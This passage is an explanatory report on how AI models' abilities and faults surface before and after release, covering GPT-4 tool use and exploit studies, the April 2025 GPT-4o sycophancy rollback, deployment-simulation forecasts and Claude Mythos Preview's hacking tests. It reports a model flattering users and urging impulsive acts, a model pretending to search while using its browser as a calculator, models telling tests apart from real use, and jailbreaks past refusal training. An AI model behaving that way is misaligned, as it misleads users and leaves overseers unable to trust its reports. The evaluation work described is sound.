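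*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) recommends that Microsoft and OpenAI test products more cautiously in the laboratory before releasing them. More time would probably have helped, especially if OpenAI had used it to finish training the model. It would have helped less with the complaints from India. Someone at Microsoft needed to read those, and the company needed a rule against launching until it had investigated them. Such a rule would have done Microsoft little harm in November 2022, but by February 2023 a delay would have been much more damaging, because ChatGPT had passed 100 million users and Google had announced Bard the day before the launch.

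## What GPT-4 proved able to do after release

Once GPT-4 was public, outsiders found new abilities in it as well as faults. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, predicted this a week after the launch. In *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) wrote that "neither OpenAI or its various deployment partners have a clue" about the full range of what GPT-4 could do. He called this a capability overhang. GPT-4 had improved sharply on difficult tests, could take images as well as text, and accepted much longer inputs, so people had far more to try. Clark expected users to find its cleverest uses over months and years, and warned that nobody could know the full range of misuse either.

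Clark worked for a competitor, but he had said the same about language models in general four months earlier. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones. People knew about each only because somebody had built a test for it, and he asked how many others nobody had thought to test for. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), which Clark co-wrote, had already described overall performance as much easier to predict than particular abilities, a pattern OpenAI later saw in GPT-4.

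GPT-3 had already shown how large an overhang can be. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised GPT-3's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that researchers described step-by-step prompting 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate a model's abilities before release. Another of his notes, *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei said that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript, and that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some abilities.

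OpenAI has since used "capability overhang" in a different sense. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) uses it for the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) applies it to the gap between countries that use AI heavily and those that don't. Either gap can exist even when everyone knows what a model can do.

### Better prompts

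The easiest way to improve a model's results is to change the prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the prompt contained five fixed examples with their answers, GPT-4 got 81.4% right. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, raised the score to 90.2% without retraining the model.

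The method, Medprompt, has three parts. Before the test, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for a large set of practice questions, and a program discards those GPT-4 got wrong. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program picks the most common answer. Together these steps cut the share of wrong answers from 18.6% to 9.8%.

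The Medprompt prompting method required no medical expertise. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with worked examples it had written itself and 83.8% with examples clinicians had written for an earlier Google system. Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 percentage points over simply asking the question on eight tests outside the main medical set, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing.

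Someone who tries many prompts on the same questions can end up with one that works only on those questions, so Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each medical dataset until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the questions set aside and 90.6% on the rest, so the method does not seem to depend on the questions they had already seen. The researchers warned that multiple-choice tests leave out much of what doctors do. Several of them had measured the 81.4% baseline soon after GPT-4's launch, so OpenAI's later updates to the model may account for some of the gain.

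### Tools, robots and specialists

A language model can do much more when a program carries out the commands it writes. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built around GPT-4. After a user types a request in plain English, GPT-4 can search the web, run code, look up instructions for laboratory equipment, or start an experiment.

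In one test, the chemists asked several models how to make seven common compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. Without web search, every model gave a wrong method for ibuprofen. GPT-4 with web search reached the pass mark for ibuprofen and got full marks every time on four other compounds, including aspirin. On two simple compounds, it did worse than some of the models without search. The chemists acknowledged that the grading was subjective.

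The researchers then had Coscientist carry out two standard reactions with a robot that measures and mixes liquids. It looked up the conditions, chose ingredients from those on the robot's plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program contained a wrong command for a heating device released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the command and ran the experiment, and chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

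People still moved the plates by hand, and in another task Coscientist needed a hint to identify three coloured liquids. The chemists had also supplied suitable ingredients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could organise known chemistry, but little evidence about whether it could invent new chemistry.

In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to 18 tools designed by chemistry experts. The system, ChemCrow, planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Human graders gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 and GPT-4 alone 4.79, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. A test of GPT-4 alone would therefore have badly underestimated what a chemist could do with it.

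Specialists also know which parts of their work are worth giving to a model. *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs* describes chemists who set GPT-4 up as seven research assistants, with separate jobs such as reading papers, writing code and interpreting data. They used it to improve how they made porous crystalline materials. Few general testers would have thought to try this task. OpenAI's red teamers included chemists, but it had recruited them mainly to look for risks.

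### Exploiting known software flaws

In the system card, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws, and worse at finding new ones. A year later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) published a result that seemed to contradict part of this. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they tested GPT-4 on 15 one-day vulnerabilities in open-source software, which are flaws that are already public but not yet fixed on some systems.

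The researchers gave GPT-4 the public description of each flaw, a web browser, search results and the means to write and run code. The program connecting these was 91 lines long. They tested on isolated copies of the software and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish their prompts. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

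An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, although it correctly identified five. Finding a flaw was much harder for it than exploiting one that somebody else had described.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, accepted that Fang and colleagues' agent was useful for automation but disputed that it had worked out the attacks itself. Rohlf found simple attack code online for 11 of the flaws, often through the first search result, and the agent could search the web. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the official description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public attack code contained. Fang and colleagues withheld their code and records, so outsiders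 could not check how often the agent had copied an existing attack.

This is a strong objection to calling the result a new hacking ability. It matters less to the owner of an unpatched system, who suffers the same damage whether the attack is original or copied. But public attack code already helps criminals without AI, so GPT-4 added danger mainly by making such attacks cheaper and easier to run in large numbers.

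Another weakness of the comparison with the system card is that the model was almost certainly not the GPT-4 of March 2023. Fang and colleagues gave 6 November 2023 as the end of its training data, more than a year after the original GPT-4 had finished training. That date and the price they paid both match GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model that OpenAI announced that day. The study combined a newer model with tools and public attack code, so it cannot show that OpenAI's security testers were wrong about the launch version. Its results on finding new flaws fit what the testers had said.

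### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can greatly improve some abilities while leaving others almost unchanged. OpenAI found that, on multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after training on human feedback. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference on tasks that take many steps. METR (2024), the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, compared several versions of GPT-4 on 195 such tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to a faulty server and research questions.

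With a simple agent program, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before fine-tuning and on 30% in the version that OpenAI released in June 2023. This gain includes the effects of both the fine-tuning before launch and an update three months later. METR may have overstated it, having spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the untuned model. METR found a comparable gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best agent.

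METR then tried to improve the June version further by adding tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. In its most elaborate agent, GPT-4 generated eight actions at every step, and a second network, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, selected one. This raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders cannot easily make a well-tuned model dramatically more capable. But it had tried only some of the obvious methods, and it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, while someone who stole the weights could do more. METR also found that two freely available agent programs did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model, so a poor result from a hastily built agent is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. One of the two used the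 same general design as the agent in the software-flaw study, so that study may have underestimated the model it tested.

Users also kept finding ways past GPT-4's refusal training. These jailbreaks gave them access to abilities OpenAI had tried to block, but did not add new ones.

### What the improvements are worth in training

Nine extra points on a medical exam are hard to compare with eight on a set of computer tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute C, and a better prompt or a new tool then raises its score on a test. If reaching the same score through training alone would have taken compute C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as training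 with five times the compute would have.

One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the tools improved results on those tests as much as increasing training computing more than 20-fold would have. They ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are minimum estimates from published comparisons like this one.

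| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
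| Agent program | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | The same |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000. Far more groups can afford that than can afford to train such a model from scratch. A developer that keeps the weights can control fine-tuning, but it has much less control over prompts and agent programs because they need no training.

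The numbers are rough. More training tends to improve almost everything a model does, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic, so a 20-fold gain on one test is not equivalent to 20 times more training overall. Most of the figures come from models older or smaller than GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how the gains would change in larger models or how far they would add up when combined. Still, their largest figure, for learning to follow instructions, fits METR's finding that fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-4 at tasks with many steps. The lack of any gain on many other tests fits OpenAI's exam scores.

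They recommended a safety buffer, in which a developer applies protective measures before a model's test scores reach the level the developer considers dangerous. METR similarly suggested adding a margin to test results. Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. METR's work on the June version would suggest at least eight percentage points on tasks like the ones it used. The gap between ChemCrow and GPT-4 on its own suggests that the right margin could be much larger for a specialist with better tools.

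### What longer testing could have found

GPT-4 probably had most of the abilities behind the medical and chemistry results when OpenAI launched it. Medprompt did not retrain the model, and three of Coscientist's four developers described an early version of their system in April 2023, within weeks of the launch. But OpenAI created the gains in the June 2023 update with further training, so testing the March version could not have measured them.

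OpenAI could have found something like Medprompt before the launch. Step-by-step prompting was public by May 2022, before GPT-4 had finished training, and OpenAI used it to test the model on school maths. Combining it with well-chosen examples and a majority vote would have taken a small team a few weeks at most. OpenAI had little reason to do this for a medical exam, but good reason to do it where a higher score would have meant more danger.

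In chemistry, OpenAI did not need more time to learn how much more useful GPT-4 was with tools, because the red teamer who found substitutes for a leukaemia drug had shown this before the launch. Coscientist went further by running the experiments.

The software flaws are a harder case. Most became public only in 2024, but the testers could have used older ones, and they could easily have written a 91-line agent. It is unclear whether the launch version of GPT-4 would have succeeded. Each attempt fed the model an average of about 347,000 tokens, or fragments of text, over many steps. OpenAI had listed GPT-4's limited capacity for text in the system card as one of its main weaknesses in this area.

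Longer testing would have been least useful for finding abilities that depend on an unusual user. Given another six months, the same 50 experts would mostly have tested the same subjects more thoroughly, and probably none of them would have tried to grow porous crystals. OpenAI needed a wider variety of testers. It could have recruited some without a public launch, for example by giving a few thousand specialists access under contract, much as it had shared GPT-2 with a handful of universities. They would not have found everything that millions of users did, but OpenAI could have acted on their results before everyone had the model.

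### How evaluators try to close the gap

Evaluators in 2026 try much harder to find a model's limits than OpenAI's testers did in 2022. *ExploitGym*, for example, tests whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A model that refuses a request can look incapable of carrying it out, so the researchers ran their main experiments under trusted-access programmes, with the models' safeguards switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. The models still had some success when the researchers turned on widely used defences in the target software.

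Each of these figures is for one model with one agent program, so a better program might raise it. The researchers also needed the developers to agree to remove the safeguards. The scores measure what a model can do when it does not refuse requests, which is the right thing to measure if the weights might leak. They do not show how much an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on.

Developers now also draw out more of a model's abilities during training by rewarding it for completing large numbers of tasks. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guessed that this had kept the overhang from undiscovered abilities stable or reduced it since GPT-4, but thought it might remain larger for messy real-world work, where success is hard to check automatically. As a cautious upper estimate, the commenter suggested assuming that better methods could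 make a model as good at messy tasks as it already is at the ones it trained on. This is one person's judgment, but it is a practical way to choose a safety margin. It works less well for abilities with no close counterpart among the training tasks, such as a specialist's unusual use of a new tool.

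## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault that testing passed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT told one user that a cafe serving soggy cereal, an idea meant as a joke, had potential. When Bing's chatbot turned hostile in 2023, people disliked it at once. Many people enjoy flattery, though, so a company is less likely to find it by asking users what they like.

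OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. It published a fuller explanation on 2 May.

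The withdrawal fixed only part of the problem. In a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It did not replace GPT-4o with a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. A developer that keeps the weights can undo a release, but it also needs a good earlier version to return to.

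### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, as it did GPT-4, and combines several reward signals to score each reply. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal strongly affects how the trained model behaves.

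Suppose that an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (These numbers are invented.)

In the April update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, so the fault may have appeared only when the changes were combined.

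### What OpenAI knew before the launch

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, comparing small groups of users on different versions | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred the update and were more likely to return daily |
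| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

The A/B test could not distinguish a better model from a more flattering one, because it measured user approval and both would have scored well. OpenAI had also trained the model on user approval. The ratings captured a person's reaction to one reply, while the harm from constant agreement may build up over weeks. The offline tests mostly measured other abilities, such as solving equations, which a model can do just as well while flattering its users.

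Accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning. Either way, it chose the numbers over the testers' judgment, and it later called that decision "the wrong call".

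The update's sycophancy is a poor example for supporters of iterative deployment, who argue that some faults appear only in public use. Users noticed it within two days. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI could have shown the new version a few hundred bad business plans and counted how many it praised. Someone had seen signs of the problem and the company went ahead with the release anyway, as happened with Bing after the complaints from India.

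### Changes to the release process

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy tests, and improve its offline and A/B tests more generally;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
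- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the first results. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and rewarded low scores. On an offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B tests are better evidence if OpenAI used the same grading for the offline test as for training, because a model can learn to score well with a particular grader.

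Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and affected the whole industry. A year later Anthropic looked at conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted by Willison).

### What only mass use can measure

Some harms are too rare to detect in a laboratory study or a small trial. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this does not show whether heavy use was the cause. The study was much too small to measure any effect on psychosis.

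OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated how common such conditions were among ChatGPT's users. The last column of the table shows how many people each percentage represents, out of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
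|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

At these rates, a study of 981 people would include on average less than one person a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70, enough to reveal a large increase if somebody was counting, but in April 2025 nobody was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

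The estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the results substantially, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. If 5 in every 10,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found four of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would flag seven people, three of them false alarms. That would match OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might instead be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

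The percentages also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been ill or suicidal without it, and a person in distress may have received a good answer. The figures cover users after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so they don't measure the April update's effects.

Mass use helped OpenAI build better tests, because OpenAI could use data from real conversations to define the problems. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or gave advice. In difficult conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. However, clinicians agreed with one another on what was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

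### Testing new models on old conversations

From late 2025 OpenAI worked on a way to get some of this information before a launch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
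2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use other AI models to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
4. Treat those rates as a forecast, and check it against real use after the release.

OpenAI piloted this method before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It used the method again for GPT-5.5. Williams and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real rates, but they used a version of the method they had updated after the model's release.

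The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, meaning those in which the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or about 7.

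Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, which matter most to a release decision, and was closer for 8 of them. It greatly underestimated one kind, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

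Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one in 10,000, so a large sample would contain some. But if a model handled one in 50 of those messages badly, the failure would occur only once in 500,000, and the method could easily miss it. The simulation also covers only a single reply. It might have caught the flattery of April 2025 if OpenAI had graded the replies for sycophancy, but it could not have shown how weeks of agreement affect someone.

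Outside researchers cannot read OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of older chats. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI also searches for unknown faults after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. This method seems less suited to detecting sycophancy, since flattery may keep a user happy while it does harm.

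### Learning at users' expense

Critics can object that OpenAI learned about these dangers from people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested an earlier model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about suicide and eating disorders.

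By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. His conversations began before the sycophantic update, so the case bears more on OpenAI's earlier releases. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Bing had shown in 2023 that long conversations needed separate testing.

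OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer must also monitor its models and be able to pause or withdraw them. This is a good reason to keep watching a model after release, but a weak defence of the April launch, because OpenAI's own staff had warned it and it had no test for a known fault. Monitoring also helps only with harms that the company is looking for. Volunteers in an alpha phase would at least know that they were testing a model.

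Commercial pressure makes such warnings harder to act on. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success, and the sycophantic version raised that rate. That October, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

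A similar conflict between tests arose in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for another ChatGPT update, reports a test in which a simulated user holds a long, difficult conversation about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, although the May model's share was higher than either. Trials with real users found no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI released the update before it had explained why the results differed, promising to investigate. These trials were better evidence than the ones in April 2025, because OpenAI looked for harmful replies as well as popularity. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small trial can miss an increase.

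## Claude Mythos Preview: for defenders, not the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic also published a full system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as 244 pages long and the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not releasing commercially.

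OpenAI had long argued that developers learn about a model's faults from public use and can then correct them. It could undo an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days, for example. With Mythos Preview, the faults were in other people's software, such as operating systems, and Anthropic could not repair them by changing its own model. A program's maintainers have to write the repair, and its users then have to install it. Anthropic therefore wanted a pre-release window, a period in which defenders have a new model and the public does not.

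### What the model could do

An attacker must find a flaw, then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner has not allowed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested both abilities. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report demonstrating any flaw it found. Copies of the model each focused on a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports.

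Within weeks the model had reported thousands of apparently serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs searching OpenBSD for flaws cost less than $20,000 in total. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to develop an attack overnight and had a working one the next morning.

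The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. The last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and the others from Anthropic.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description | 83% | 67% |
| Working exploits for Firefox 147's JavaScript engine | 181 in 250 attempts | 2 in several hundred attempts |
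| Full control of a program, in about 7,000 runs on open-source code | 10 | 0 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack | 22 steps | 16 steps |

The difference is much larger for writing exploits than for reproducing known flaws. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates a website's code from the rest of the computer. Almost all the successful attempts also used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. The 181 exploits are good evidence that the model could attack reliably, but not that it found 181 different ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

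The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is useful because it comes from outside the company. It reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

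In April, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment. By mid-May, about five weeks later, the institute had tested a newer version. This version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to the institute's finding quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

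Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made it better at repairing flaws. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, so it has to control who uses the model or block certain requests.

### How Project Glasswing worked

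Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

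The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure their devices, and simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

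Anthropic monitored use with classifiers for three kinds of activity: work with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; work that defenders sometimes need but that could do great harm, such as writing exploits; and common defensive work, such as looking for flaws. The classifiers did not block any of it, because defenders often have to write an exploit to find out how serious a flaw is. The choice of partners was therefore the main protection, since monitoring could only detect misuse after it had begun.

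Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. In the full procedure, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced each flaw, judged its severity, checked whether a fix already existed, and then sent the project's maintainers a detailed report. Some maintainers asked to get findings without waiting for these checks, and by 22 May Anthropic had sent most of its reports that way. Anthropic normally waited 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix became available if that came sooner, to give users time to update.

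On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they are based in more than 15 countries and work in areas such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

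### What defenders found and repaired

Mozilla gave the most detailed account of any organisation using the model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had helped to find for Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) classed 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Several flaws that AI had helped to find were 15 or 20 years old. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, so even a high-severity flaw was not necessarily enough on its own.

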